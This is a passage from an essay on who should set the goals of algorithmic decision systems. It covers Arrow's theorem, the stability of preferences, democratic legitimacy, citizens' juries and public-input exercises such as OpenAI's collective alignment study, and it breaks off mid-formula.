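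The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that the trouble isn't peculiar to majority voting. If there are at least three options, no rule can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a consistent group ranking and also meet three conditions:

- If everybody ranks one option above another, the group does too.
- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
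- No single person's ranking always prevails.

Arrow's theorem, as he stated it, doesn't apply to averaged ratings, because ratings contain more information than rankings. Averages always put the options in order, without cycles. But this works only if one person's numbers mean the same as another's. Amartya Sen later showed that the impossibility returns if the numbers can't be compared between people. The 2020 exercise assumed that a "9" from a surgeon and a "9" from a patient's mother express the same strength of conviction.

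Averaging can also break the second condition when each person's weights have to add up to 100%. Suppose one participant gives urgency 60%, survival 30% and efficiency 10%, and another gives them 5%, 15% and 80%. On average, urgency outweighs survival by 32.5% to 22.5%. If efficiency is taken off the list and the remaining weights are scaled back up to 100%, the first participant gives urgency 67% and survival 33%, the second gives them 25% and 75%, and survival outweighs urgency by 54% to 46%. Neither participant has changed their mind about urgency and survival. The second had put most of their weight on efficiency, which left little to influence the other two goals. Whoever draws up the list of goals can therefore affect how the goals on it rank. The lung exercise left out quality of life after a transplant, partly because the network collected too little data to predict it.

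An average can also hide disagreement. In Alcorn's analysis of urgency against survival, both patients and hospital staff had given extreme answers in both directions, but the averages showed only a moderate preference. A committee that saw only the averages could mistake two opposed groups for people with moderate views. Alcorn warned the committee that the exercise was not an opinion survey and told it to read the comments alongside the ratings. That is sound advice for any exercise of this kind, and following it moves a committee away from aggregating answers and towards exchanging reasons.

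### Whether people give the same answer twice

Any such method assumes that people have stable preferences. Boerstler and colleagues (2024), in *On the Stability of Moral Preferences*, tested this by asking people the same questions about which of two patients should get the only available kidney, in ten sessions over two weeks. In controversial cases, participants changed their answers 10% to 18% of the time on average, and more often when they found the decision difficult. Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, followed more than 400 people over three to five sessions and found that they changed their answers 6% to 20% of the time. For some participants, the considerations that best explained their choices also changed, and models trained on their earlier answers became worse at predicting later ones.

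How much this matters depends on what the answers are for. Suppose 60% of a large population favour the younger patient, and everyone has a 15% chance of giving the opposite of their real view. A survey would then show 57% in favour (0.6 × 0.85 + 0.4 × 0.15). Random changes push the result towards an even split but don't reverse it. In a group of eight laboratory workers, however, two changed minds could turn a majority into a minority. A larger sample won't help if the news or the wording of a question pushes everybody the same way.

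Some changes in people's ratings are improvements. The lung committee's members discussed the public's answers and comments, and planned to repeat the exercise themselves afterwards. If a patient's comment persuaded a doctor to give survival more weight the second time, treating that change as noise would be a mistake. A committee has to ask people for their reasons as well as their ratings to tell such improvements from noise.

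### Voting on each decision

An older project shows that a group can combine its values without agreeing on one set of weights. In 2019 Min Kyung Lee and colleagues published *WeBuildAI*, which describes a trial with a Pittsburgh charity that takes surplus food from shops to organisations serving people in need. Deciding where to send each delivery could mean weighing distance against need, because a nearby organisation was often not the one in greatest need. Donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and the charity's staff each helped to build a model of their own views, either by comparing pairs of possible recipients or by writing rules. For every delivery, each person's model ranked the recipients, and the software combined the rankings by a Borda count, which gives an option more points the higher it stands in each ranking. A human dispatcher then saw the top recommendations.

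This design preserves more disagreement than the lung score does. A volunteer who cares mostly about distance and a shelter manager who cares mostly about poverty both have a vote on every delivery, and neither has to accept a compromise weight. Participants could also inspect and correct their own models, which partly addresses the problem of unstable answers.

But a Borda count uses rankings, so Arrow's theorem applies to it in full. Suppose three models rank shelter A first, B second and C third, while two rank B first, C second and A third. With two points for first place and one for second, B wins by 7 points to A's 6. If C closes for the day, A beats B by three votes to two. Whether A or B gets the food therefore depends on whether C is on the list, even though C would not get the food in either case.

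A charity can accept that because another delivery will come tomorrow and a dispatcher can overrule the software. It would be much harder to defend to a lung patient. The single formula captures less of people's disagreement, but a patient can calculate her own score from the published weights, see how a five-point change affects it, and tell the board that it was wrong.

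## Who has the authority to set the goal

Even some critics of the new lung score accept that the board had the final say. They could be right about that and also right that the board chose a bad weight, because a body entitled to make a decision can still make it badly. Nor does a good goal show that the right people set it, since somebody with no right to decide can happen to choose well.

### Legitimacy, acceptance and good results

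A body is legitimate if it has a rightful claim to make decisions for other people. In *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, Stone and Mittelstadt (2024) complain that researchers who write about the legitimacy of decision systems often end up discussing something else.

Following the sociologist Max Weber, many social scientists call an institution legitimate to the extent that people believe it is. A survey can measure this belief, but the belief can be wrong. Volkswagen and Enron had good reputations until their misconduct came out. Stone and Mittelstadt expect such mistakes to be common with decision systems, because people stop questioning services they use every day, software looks objective, and companies often keep secret how it works. Public acceptance still matters in practice, since an organisation that loses public support may have to change what it does.

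Stone and Mittelstadt separate the question of who may hold power from the questions of how they use it and for what purpose. Others discuss the quality of decisions, including fairness and accuracy, which concern how power is used. If you invest well and your friend spends impulsively, you would manage your friend's money better than your friend does, but that doesn't entitle you to take it over. Illegitimate power can also have good uses. The apartheid government had no right to rule South Africa, yet it was justified in enforcing the law against murder.

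*When is automated decision making legitimate?* also puts legitimacy before fairness. If people object that the police use face recognition to oppress them, making the software equally accurate for every race does not answer their objection. But the chapter judges legitimacy partly by whether a system has good reasons behind it and predicts well, and Stone and Mittelstadt think this repeats the mistake.

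### Six possible authorities

Many people might claim the right to set the goal of COMPAS, a score that helped a Florida county decide whom to release before trial. Someone had to choose what the score would predict and how to weigh detaining harmless people against releasing dangerous ones.

The company that built a bail score knows the software best, but that doesn't qualify it to decide how many wrongful detentions a county should accept. Societies do leave most business decisions to companies, and an insurer, for example, may set its own premiums within the law. Writing for Publix, the philosopher Annette Zimmermann describes and rejects another argument for leaving decisions about AI to large technology companies, which is that only they have the know-how, resources and speed to compete with undemocratic rivals. That argument has little bearing on a bail score in any case.

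Professional experts have a better claim, since people sensibly defer to pilots and surgeons. Schuster and Kilov (2025), in *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment*, point out that such deference needs good grounds for thinking the expert is likely to be right. A biopsy can settle a disagreement between two dermatologists about a mole, but no test settles a disagreement between two ethicists. MedEthEx, an early program that gave doctors ethical advice, avoided this problem by learning from one ethicist, and it had no way to learn from two who disagreed. A criminologist can tell a county how many people would be detained at each threshold, but whether that is too many is a moral question.

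Legislators usually settle public disputes about values. Voters can remove them, and they can delegate the details to an agency with specialist staff. This process often leaves the goal unclear. The chapter on legitimacy cites research on American housing authorities that gave veterans priority over households with especially heavy rents, although helping those households seems closer to the policy's basic purpose. The authorities rarely explained why. Using software to predict an outcome would at least have required them to specify which outcome they wanted to predict.

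Courts must hear both sides and give reasons, and they can protect people whose votes politicians don't need. They are better at ruling goals out than at choosing them. The Dutch judges who stopped the SyRI fraud system said it was not their task to weigh the competing interests, and the South African court left the government to set the new grant threshold.

The people affected know what a decision does to them and have the most to lose. In *Democratizing Algorithmic Fairness*, Wong notes that moral philosophers have long thought it wrong, other things being equal, to impose a serious risk on people without their consent. But COMPAS affects both defendants and future victims of crime, who may want opposite things from it.

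Finally, a county could leave the choice to all its citizens. Any of them may become a defendant or a victim, and the courts act in all their names. But few citizens have time to study error rates, and those who never expect to be arrested may care too little about people who are.

### The argument for democratic choice

The case for giving the decision to citizens or their representatives runs like this:

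1. Whoever sets a system's goal settles a reasonable disagreement about values.
2. Settling it exercises power over the people the system affects.
3. Such power needs either a justification those people can accept or an equal say for them in how it is used.
4. So people should set the goals of decision systems democratically.

Wong uses the dispute over COMPAS to defend the claim about values. Since no realistic score can satisfy both the judges' measure of fairness and the defendants', choosing a measure favours somebody's interests. Wong concludes that fairness is a political question before it is a technical one. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, reaches a similar conclusion from the economics of delegation. An AI system acts for several people at once, including its developers, its users and those it makes decisions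 about, and their aims conflict. Somebody therefore has to specify which people count before it makes sense to ask whether the system does what they want.

The law professor Danielle Citron has explained that power can also shift to programmers, without anybody intending it, when they have to interpret the vague rules they are turning into code. An American agency normally has to publish a draft of a new rule and invite comments, but a programmer's interpretation can have the same effect on claimants without either step.

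Aytac's *Big Tech, Algorithmic Power, and Democratic Control* objects that the few companies running the largest social networks and search engines decide for everybody, through their ranking software, whose views people see. The objection applies whatever the companies decide. Even a feed that simply mirrors users' existing tastes is not neutral, because it makes it harder for a minority opinion to win people over.

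The idea of a justification that people can accept comes from Reuben Binns, who borrows Rawls's notion of public reason. Under this notion, rules that bind everyone should rest on reasons that all reasonable people can share, which excludes, for example, the doctrines of one religion. Binns asks the same of organisations that use decision systems. A bank that refused someone a loan would have to defend its statistics and its idea of fairness in terms the applicant could reasonably accept.

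Binns's version doesn't lead to democratic choice on its own. A bank that can give such a defence meets the third premise without anyone voting on credit scores. The argument for democratic choice must also show that shared reasons can't settle the question, and Stone and Mittelstadt argue that they often can't. Rawls meant public reason mainly for constitutional basics such as free speech, where agreement is easier. It can't settle how many wrongful detentions are worth one prevented crime, because reasonable people weigh the effects on jobs, families and public safety differently. Stone and Mittelstadt allow exceptions for groups with similar values, such as a profession, and for systems so influential that they belong to the basic structure of society. Where no answer is acceptable to all, an equal say at least ensures that nobody's view counts for more than anybody else's.

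### Which choices are technical

Many choices in a system have nothing to do with values, which is an objection to the first premise. A county doesn't need a vote to choose a programming language, for example. But a choice that looks technical can still matter a great deal to the people affected, as the use of juvenile probation records in Allegheny County's child-welfare score did.

Stone and Mittelstadt would let elected bodies set general limits and leave the technical decisions to experts. They compare this to insurance, where a parliament decides who may sell policies, how much capital insurers need and what discrimination is illegal, but doesn't set each customer's premium.

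A general limit is sensible, but it can leave the main dispute unsettled. If a law had required COMPAS to be fair, its makers and its critics could both have claimed that the law supported them. Wong adds that existing discrimination law may be a poor guide, because software can disadvantage groups that no law mentions and legislation changes slowly. One solution is to make developers report any choice between two versions of a system that are about equally accurate but distribute the errors differently. An elected body, or an agency that answers to it, would then choose between those versions, and the experts could decide the rest.

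### Whether people can leave

The second premise is weak if people can easily avoid a system. Someone who dislikes a music app's recommendations can delete the app, so the company hardly needs a mandate from voters to decide what the app recommends.

Stone and Mittelstadt argue that consent justifies power only if people know enough about the system to make a considered choice and have reasonable alternatives. Many people don't know that software is judging them. A defendant can't pick a court that doesn't use risk scores, and a parent may find that the only school without algorithmic admissions is too far away. Poor people usually have the fewest alternatives, so if only consent could make a system legitimate, they would be the most likely to live under illegitimate ones.

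Leaving may not help with social networks either, because a person who deletes an account still lives among voters who get their news there. Aytac cites a 2017 figure that Facebook and Google supplied about 70% of the visits news websites received from other sites. In 2016, Facebook had started to favour posts from friends and family over publishers, and far fewer people saw the publishers' stories. The figure is nine years old, but the argument depends only on some companies having this kind of influence. It doesn't extend to every private system, since an online shop that ranks shoes badly has little power over anyone.

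### Whether results matter more

Some philosophers reject the third premise. They think power is legitimate if it achieves good ends better than any feasible alternative would. On this view, if a panel of doctors would save more lives than a public vote, the panel should set the lung score.

Stone and Mittelstadt would answer with the example of the friend's finances, but the comparison is less convincing for public systems. Your friend has a special claim to decide what happens to the money because it is theirs, whereas a bail threshold belongs to nobody in particular. Whether citizens, a judge or a company sets the threshold, defendants will live under somebody else's judgement. Competence therefore seems much more relevant here. Stone and Mittelstadt accept that democratic choice may be less accurate, and think that legitimate power justifies the loss. In a hospital, though, less accurate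 decisions could kill patients.

A better reply is that people often disagree about which results are good. Doctors may know which formula would minimise deaths on the transplant waiting list, and if everybody agreed on that aim, there would be a strong case for letting doctors choose the formula. But patients disagree about how to weigh those deaths against years of life after a transplant. Doctors can't show that they get better results on this question, because the disagreement is about what counts as a better result.

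Schuster and Kilov discuss the Condorcet jury theorem, a well-known argument for trusting large numbers of people that has the same problem. Suppose voters independently answer a yes-or-no question and each has a 60% chance of being right. A majority vote among three people is right 65% of the time, and among 101 people about 98% of the time. If each has only a 40% chance, a majority vote among 101 people is right about 2% of the time. This explains why software can learn to label photographs well from many ordinary people's labels. But the theorem helps only if there is a right answer and we have grounds to think most people are better than chance at finding it. Nobody knows how to check this for a question such as whether a self-driving car should protect its passengers over pedestrians.

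Schuster and Kilov add that public input alone doesn't make a system legitimate. A company that asks a million people for their moral views can still decide which questions to ask and what to do with the answers.

### Whether existing institutions are enough

In *Against “Democratizing AI”*, Himmelreich (2022) opposes calls to involve more people in more decisions about AI. Himmelreich argues that these calls don't answer a real need for legitimacy, and that wider participation would duplicate existing governance. Himmelreich also argues that it would take so many resources that it leads to injustice, create new moral problems, and be the wrong remedy for the injustices that motivate it. Himmelreich would instead make the executive and administrative parts of government more democratic.

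Laws already let employers choose staff and courts detain defendants, and Stone and Mittelstadt accept that such powers need no second authorisation. They disagree with Himmelreich about whether using AI changes this. By their account, Himmelreich thinks that AI creates no new demand for legitimacy because governments use it in systems that already coerce people. They reply that a new demand arises whenever somebody new gains power over people or an existing authority gains a new kind of power. COMPAS, for example, gave a company influence over detention that had belonged to the state.

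This reply depends on who actually makes the choice. Allegheny County's officials commissioned their child-welfare tool, have its weights and could order a version without probation records, so the power to set its goal has arguably stayed with the body that already had it. But a court that buys a secret formula can't inspect or change the goal, so the vendor has gained that power without any law granting it.

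The resource objection also has some force, because consultations favour people with time to take part, and a well-organised group can easily dominate them. The 2020 exercise on lung weights, for example, reached few patients who were still waiting for a transplant. An agency supervised by a legislature might do more than an open meeting to protect patients who don't attend.

Himmelreich's position is closer to Stone and Mittelstadt's than this exchange suggests, since all three want to use existing institutions. Others are less willing to give up on wider participation. In *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025) treat eight common arguments against democratizing AI as misconceptions.

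Existing institutions are least suited to setting a goal when the people who run them have a personal stake in it. Aytac thinks governments should not control how social networks rank political posts, because politicians could use the ranking to stay in power. Aytac proposes boards of randomly selected citizens with binding authority over the ranking software. No party or company could choose the members, and the members would not face re-election.

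### Shortcuts and minorities

The philosopher Cristina Lafont objects to giving such bodies the power to make policy. Lafont argues that citizens govern themselves only if they can reflect on the rules they live under and endorse them as at least reasonable. In Lafont's view, arrangements that expect citizens to defer blindly to experts or a randomly chosen few are shortcuts that bypass the citizens themselves. As Aytac reports, Lafont also points out that voters can't hold such bodies to account through elections.

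Random selection gives every citizen an equal chance of a seat, but not equal influence. If a board of 100 people decides for 50 million, almost nobody has any influence after the draw. Aytac answers that the members will share most citizens' interests. They may well do so at first, but after months of hearings they could hold views that other citizens have had no chance to consider and would have to take on trust. Lafont's objection is much weaker against a board that publishes its reasons and leaves the decision to a body that voters can remove. For a political news feed, Aytac would object that this arrangement returns power to the politicians. Neither side has a complete solution for that case.

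Elections have a different weakness, because a minority can have an equal vote and still lose every time. If 90% of a town's voters wanted its housing software to preserve segregation, a vote would not make that goal acceptable. In *What does it mean for AI to be democratic?*, Masley warns of a "homogenizing democracy" in which people assume the majority knows the true values and push minorities to go along with them. Masley contrasts this with norms that stop Christians from forcing other people to attend church.

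Public reason is more useful here than it was for choosing weights. It can exclude a goal that people can defend only by appealing to one group's religion or to racial preference, though it can't determine the right threshold for a bail score. A constitution can make such exclusions binding and let courts enforce them. The majority then chooses among the remaining goals. It can still be unfair in many ways that no right forbids, so the people who lose also need a way to reopen the decision.

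### Who counts, and whose norms

Before people can decide anything democratically, somebody has to say who they are. Democratic theorists call this the boundary problem. One common answer gives a say to everyone whose interests a decision affects, and another gives it only to people whom somebody can force to obey the decision:

| | A county's threshold for detaining defendants | A social network's ranking of posts |
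| --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone affected | Defendants, their families and employers, possible victims, taxpayers | Users, people the posts are about, and voters who never log in, possibly in many countries |
| Everyone subject to it | Anyone the county's courts could detain | Arguably nobody, since nobody has to use the network |

The narrower rule may exclude everybody from decisions that shape their elections, and the broader one may include most of the world. The broader rule is also circular. Whom a decision affects depends on the options, so somebody has to draw up the options before anyone can list the people affected. If the county considers only different thresholds, addicts who have never been arrested may have little at stake, but they have a lot at stake if it also considers closing part of the jail and spending the money on drug treatment.

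Treating the right to vote and the right to be heard as separate solves part of the problem. A county's voters can authorise a threshold because the courts act in their name and they can replace the officials responsible. People who are affected but can't vote, such as resident foreigners, can still have a right to give evidence, see the reasons and challenge the result. These rights don't give them equal power, but they make it harder for the county to ignore them, without requiring a worldwide election.

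The boundary becomes harder to draw when a company builds a system in one country and sells it in another. Suppose a developer designs a bail score for a country with long sentences and many violent crimes, and gives heavy weight to avoiding the release of people who then reoffend. A court in a more peaceful country buys it. The people it might detain live in the second country and must obey its laws, so there is a stronger case for using that country's norms. The EU's AI Act follows a similar principle, since it covers systems used in the EU even if their developers are elsewhere.

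A buyer can apply its own norms only if the contract lets it see and change the target, the weights and the threshold. A small country may have to take the product as it is, and then the developer's choices apply by default. LaCroix sees the same imbalance within countries, where the communities that predictive policing affects most have the least access to ways of correcting it.

Local norms should not always prevail. If a government wanted software to keep a minority out of good housing, a foreign developer should refuse to build it. The developer needs no authority over that country to refuse, because refusing to help with an injustice is different from choosing how another country should divide its housing among people with equal claims.

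### Letting several goals coexist

People often don't need a common decision, though all this assumes they do. One employer can look for experience while another looks for talent, and readers can choose between newspapers. If several systems pursue different goals, nobody has to impose one answer on everyone, minorities don't have to win a vote, and people can compare the results.

This works only if people have real alternatives. According to the chapter on legitimacy, American law requires governments to have a rational basis for their decisions partly because nobody else makes those decisions. If the welfare office turns someone away, they can't apply to a rival one. The law usually lets companies decide for bad reasons, on the theory that better competitors will replace them. But the chapter argues that people still expect reasons when the stakes are high. Few would tolerate an employer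 who chose staff by the colour of their shoes, even if other employers were hiring.

Competition also fails when the competitors all use the same system. Suppose ten employers each interview 20% of applicants, and everyone applies to all ten:

| | Employers judge independently | Employers use the same software |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average number of interviews per applicant | 2 | 2 |
| Applicants with no interview | 11% | 80% |
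| Applicants with ten interviews | Almost none | 20% |

If the same people apply to ten employers, and each employer independently rejects 80% of them, about 11% will be rejected by all ten (0.8 to the power of ten). If the employers all use the same software to make the same decisions, that share rises to 80%, even though no employer has become more selective. The real difference would be smaller, because even independent employers tend to like the same people. Uniform rejection can also be reasonable, as when ten haulage firms turn away everyone without a driving licence. But an error or a badly chosen goal in shared software can shut people out of a whole line of work, and a single employer won't see the pattern in its own records.

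Having several suppliers may not solve this. If their systems all predict how long an applicant will stay in the job, they may all reject the same women. Using different suppliers protects people only if the systems have different goals or make different errors, and a regulator would have to compare decisions across employers to find out whether they do.

Reformers have proposed breaking up the largest social network companies or letting users choose their own ranking software from an app store. Aytac thinks both would disperse power but sacrifice too much. Smaller networks connect fewer people, and users with very different feeds might no longer share a public debate. That fragmentation is a prediction, however, and people still argued about politics when they read different newspapers. The stronger objection is that feeds affect people who didn't choose them. If a user enjoys posts that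 spread lies about a neighbour, the neighbour isn't protected by being able to choose a different feed. User choice is therefore a good way to settle matters of taste, within limits that protect other people.

Only one patient can receive a donor heart, so if two formulas rank different patients first, only one formula can be followed. A country could let each region use its own formula, but then a patient's chances would depend on their address, and those who could afford to travel might register in several regions. It could instead draw lots to decide which formula ranks the patients for each heart. Somebody would still have to decide which formulas go into the draw and how often each should be chosen, and that decision would apply to every patient on the list.

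## Public deliberation over goals and how it is organised

Whoever has the authority to set a system's goal can first ask members of the public to think the choice through. Suppose a welfare office wants software to choose which benefit claimants to investigate for fraud. The software could aim to recover as much money as possible, or to avoid investigating people who have done nothing wrong. Few people have had to choose between these goals, and their first answer may depend on whether they last read about a benefit cheat or a falsely accused family.

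Public deliberation is an organised exchange of reasons among members of the public that ends in a joint judgement. The office could also involve people in other ways:

| Method | What the office would do | How it differs from public deliberation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Survey | Ask 2,000 people which aim matters more | People answer alone, without hearing anyone else's reasons |
| Vote | Hold a referendum on the two aims | Voters may debate, but nobody has to listen or give a reason |
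| Written consultation | Publish a plan and invite comments | Comments go to the office, not to other citizens, and tend to come from people with time and strong views |
| Stakeholder committee | Bring together a claimants' charity, the investigators' union and the finance ministry | Members argue for their organisations |
| Participatory design | Have claimants and caseworkers help to build the software | Participants usually work on a product whose purpose somebody has already chosen |

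A group can record its disagreement in a joint judgement. In *Public(s)-in-the-Loop*, Shen, Cabrera and colleagues (2020) point out that deliberation may not end in consensus, but people can still learn why others care about something. In the dispute over COMPAS, they would want officials to hear why false positives matter so much to defendants, which officials would not learn from a count of votes for each fairness measure. They suggest that participants could write a policy proposal together instead of voting.

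### A citizens' jury, step by step

In a citizens' jury, a small group of people hear evidence for several days, discuss it and report their conclusions. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) describes two juries on automated decisions, held in Manchester and Coventry in February 2019. Each had 18 jurors and followed the same five-day programme. The sponsors were a health research centre and the Information Commissioner's Office, the British data protection regulator.

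How the question is worded can settle much of the answer. The British jurors had to say whether AI systems should explain their decisions "even if that results in less accurate decisions". There was good reason to mention the loss of accuracy. In one survey, 88% of 170 doctors preferred AI that explains itself, but nobody had asked them to give up accuracy for it. However, van der Veer and colleagues admit that they assumed the trade-off, and that a simple model is sometimes as accurate as a complex one.

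The ballot also offered three automated systems for each situation, with no option to use none of them. A juror who doubted that AI could judge "something as abstract as potential to reoffend" could say so only in the comments. This omission matters because a survey by the RSA, a British charity that ran its own jury on automated decisions, found that 60% of people opposed such systems in recruitment and criminal justice.

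A panel of three outsiders checked the British materials for bias towards accuracy or explanation. Such a panel can catch a slanted presentation, but it may not notice an assumption that both sides share. If the welfare office asks jurors to weigh money against wrongful investigations, it leaves out the possibility that a phone call before each investigation would improve the results on both. The office could reduce this risk by letting jurors add options and reject the question.

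Organisers then choose the jurors, ideally by lot. To do this, they write to randomly chosen addresses and draw a group from those who accept, so that it resembles the population in age, sex and other characteristics. The British organisers instead advertised, mainly on a job website, and selected 36 of 451 applicants to match the census. They also tried to match the public's attitudes, and 64% of both the jurors and the respondents to a national survey were uncomfortable with fully automating more decisions as systems improve. Even so, people who answer an advert for a week's paid work may differ from other people in unmeasured ways.

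Each juror received £500 plus £25 for expenses, which makes it easier for people on low incomes to take part. These payments total £18,900 before the cost of facilitators, witnesses and rooms. A government could easily justify that for a national fraud system, but a town could not afford a jury for every program it buys.

A jury is also too small to measure public opinion. If the public were evenly split between two options, a random group of 18 would favour one of them by at least 12 to 6 about 24% of the time. When the British juries considered recruitment software, the Manchester jurors divided equally between the three systems, while 14 of the 18 in Coventry chose the same one. A sponsor who had held only one of these juries would have got a misleading result. Holding two or more is a useful check, and the jurors' reasons can be worth having even when their vote is a poor estimate of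 public opinion.

The jurors next heard witnesses. According to the Jefferson Center, the American organisation that devised citizens' juries and helped run these two, the programme began with an introduction to AI and the relevant law. Two experts then argued for opposite priorities. On the third and fourth days, the jurors read about each situation, watched a video of someone who worked in the field and heard a presentation. They discussed each system's advantages and drawbacks in small groups, then voted anonymously. They could give up to three reasons for each vote.

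The choice of witnesses was uneven. The jurors heard from a patient waiting for a kidney and a support worker for people with strokes in the medical cases. They heard from recruitment staff and criminal justice experts in the other cases, but not from job applicants or defendants. Van der Veer and colleagues accept that this may have affected the comparison. A jury on the fraud software would need to hear from both an investigator and someone the office had wrongly investigated.

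The British juries' work suggests that people without technical training can help judge such systems after a few days. The jurors noticed a problem that an engineer could have missed. Only people well enough for a transplant receive a kidney, so the records contain little about how sicker patients would do with one, and software that learns from those records could underestimate sicker patients' chances. Jurors do need help, and Shen and colleagues call for tools that explain to non-experts what each measure of fairness would mean in practice.

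### What the British jurors chose

The table gives the votes of all 36 jurors:

| System | Stroke diagnosis | Kidney matching | Recruitment | Criminal justice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Less accurate than a human expert, full explanation | 0 | 1 | 7 | 15 |
| As accurate as an expert, partial explanation | 5 | 2 | 20 | 13 |
| More accurate than an expert, no explanation | 31 | 33 | 9 | 8 |

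The jurors thought that a patient mainly needs the right diagnosis or a kidney that matches. In recruitment, they doubted that there is always one best person for a job, and wanted rejected applicants to find out how to improve. In criminal justice, they worried more about biased data and the lasting effects of a wrong decision. HeRC, a health research centre in Manchester, adds that most jurors saw no general need to explain automated decisions where people would not usually explain theirs.

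Discussion did not remove the need for a voting rule. In the criminal justice case, the system with a full explanation came first with 15 votes. But if the middle system was the second choice of the eight jurors who chose the most accurate one, it would have beaten the winner by 21 votes to 15 in a two-way vote.

Because the answers varied so much, van der Veer and colleagues advise governments to set different rules on explanation for different fields. The accuracy figures were invented to make the choices clear, so a welfare office would have to present its own figures to its own jury.

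Finally, the sponsor should reply. In the RSA's description of a citizens' jury, decision-makers respond to the proposals directly and publicly. In a useful reply, the welfare office would say whether it accepts each recommendation and give reasons for any refusal. Dollbo's (2023) master's thesis, *Deliberating AI*, which favours public deliberation on government AI, lists lack of follow-through and manipulation among the main challenges. The British regulator did use its juries' findings, in guidance that organisations should consider the context when they explain AI decisions, though it might have reached that view anyway. Lafont's objection to shortcuts largely doesn't apply to a jury of this kind, because it only advises.

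### Turning a recommendation into a formula

If the jury tells the welfare office to "put need first", an engineer can't program that instruction until the office makes it more specific. The office could change the target, so that the software predicts deliberate fraud instead of any overpayment. A family that misread a form would then get a letter instead of an investigation, but the office would need records that distinguish fraud from mistakes, and these may only reflect what earlier investigators believed. The office could also use a weight, which subtracts a penalty from the software's objective whenever the office investigates somebody it has paid correctly. Or it could adopt a constraint, for example that at least half of all investigations must uncover an overpayment.

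These versions can lead to very different results. Imagine that the software sorts 700 claimants into groups of 100, 200 and 400, and that each group contains 60 people who have received €3,000 too much. An investigation costs €300 and always recovers the money if there is any to recover:

| Version of the goal | People investigated | Of these, paid correctly | Money recovered after costs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
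| Recover the most money | 700 | 520 | €330,000 |
| Same, with a €100 penalty | 700 | 520 | €330,000 |
| Same, with a €500 penalty | 300 | 180 | €270,000 |
| Same, but half of investigations must uncover an overpayment | 150 | 75 | €180,000 |
| Same, with a €1,000 penalty | 100 | 40 | €150,000 |

(The last column leaves out the penalties, which exist only in the formula.)

The €100 penalty does not change the software's recommendations. In the largest group, 15% of people have received too much, so an investigation brings in €150 on average after costs. The other 85% would be investigated without cause, so the average penalty is €85. Because this is less than €150, the software still recommends investigating everyone. The office could truthfully announce that it had built the jury's recommendation into the formula while investigating the same people as before.

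Whoever chooses the size of the penalty therefore has more control over the outcome than the jurors who asked for one. If officials need to meet a savings target, they have a reason to choose a small penalty. The best protection is to show the jurors a table like this before they go home and ask which row they meant. Jurors don't need to understand the software to answer. They may disagree, because people who would choose different rows can all support "put need first", but the office would then at least know that it has no clear instruction.

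### Public input on the rules for ChatGPT

OpenAI has tried a version of this on a larger scale. Its Model Spec sets out how its AI models should behave. For *Collective alignment* (2025), the company recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries and showed them questions on sensitive subjects, each with four possible answers from a chatbot. The participants ranked the answers and explained their choices. One of OpenAI's models then ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, and the participants agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time.

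People reacted to examples that OpenAI had chosen and never read the document itself, so the 80% agreement doesn't show that they approved of it. The company also warns that the model had been trained on data about human preferences, which probably influenced how it interpreted the rules. Some of the agreement may therefore come from that training.

Researchers and an AI model turned the disagreements into proposed changes, and OpenAI reviewed these internally. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), a news summary, describes what followed:

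| What participants wanted | What OpenAI did |
| --- | --- |
| More freedom for political content | Clarified that its models may write such content for a broad audience |
| Political content tailored to particular people | Refused, because of the risk of targeting individuals on a large scale |
| Erotica for consenting adults | Postponed a decision until it had done more research |

The refusal may well have been right, since someone who ranks four answers to one question has little reason to think about a campaign that sends a different message to every voter. But a jury could have heard this argument, questioned the company about it and perhaps changed its mind. OpenAI's participants worked alone and never had to reach a joint judgement, so the exercise was closer to a survey that also collected reasons. The company acknowledges that people judged each behaviour without weighing it against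 other principles, and that better methods would give them more time to deliberate. OpenAI also did not ask participants whether the final proposals reflected what they meant.

*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), by OpenAI researchers, uses data from the same study to show how people's reasons can become a score. Participants had rated criteria for a good answer from −10 to 10 and could add their own. Each criterion contributes its average rating multiplied by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. If 16 people give a criterion an average rating of 5, it contributes 5 × 2 = 10. If one person adds a criterion, rates it 10 and nobody else sees it, it also contributes 10 × 1 = 10. With a square root instead, the first criterion would contribute twice as much as the second. The choice of root is a judgement about how far the number of raters should outweigh strength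 of feeling.

The researchers also made a shorter version with up to four popular and compatible criteria for each question. One question came from a manager who wanted to avoid hiring women and not be sued for it. Some participants wanted the chatbot to object on moral grounds, and others wanted it not to judge the manager. The shorter version contains neither criterion, so readers can't tell that people disagreed. Hitzig and colleagues warn that the shorter version often reflects the dominant views among participants. Leaving out the other criteria made little difference to their test results, since both versions ranked pairs of answers the same way about 90% of the time.

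The follow-up study also suggests that a sponsor can go back to participants months later. Of the roughly 1,000 people in the first study, 685 returned to judge new answers. A welfare office could recall its jurors once engineers had built the fraud software.

OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, published in March 2026, says the company is still investing in such exercises. However, OpenAI decides what to do with the results. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an article in the *California Law Review*, argues that the constitution Anthropic wrote for its Claude models also leaves the company in charge. It adds that such thorough rules make questions look settled when the public should still be debating them.

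### Language models as mediators and participants

Juries are small partly because 10,000 people can't hold a conversation together. In 2024, Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, published an experiment with software meant to help with this problem, named the Habermas Machine after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. People in small groups wrote their opinions on a political question. A language model drafted statements that the group might accept, and the software predicted how each member would rank them and chose the one with the most predicted support. The members then criticised that statement, and the software revised it. The study's 5,734 participants preferred the software's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. Groups also tended to be less divided afterwards.

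The members of each group did not talk to one another, so the experiment tested whether software could find wording that a group would endorse. A welfare office needs more than agreed wording, because almost everyone could endorse a statement that it should "fight fraud while treating claimants fairly" and the engineers would still not know what penalty to use.

Other researchers have let language models deliberate among themselves. Flechtner (2026), in *The Deliberative Deficit*, reports 1,980 discussions between groups of five AI agents, on 12 topics from real citizens' assemblies. One of the measures asks whether people who share reasons also share conclusions. For two people it is

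1 − 2 × |*c* − *p*|,

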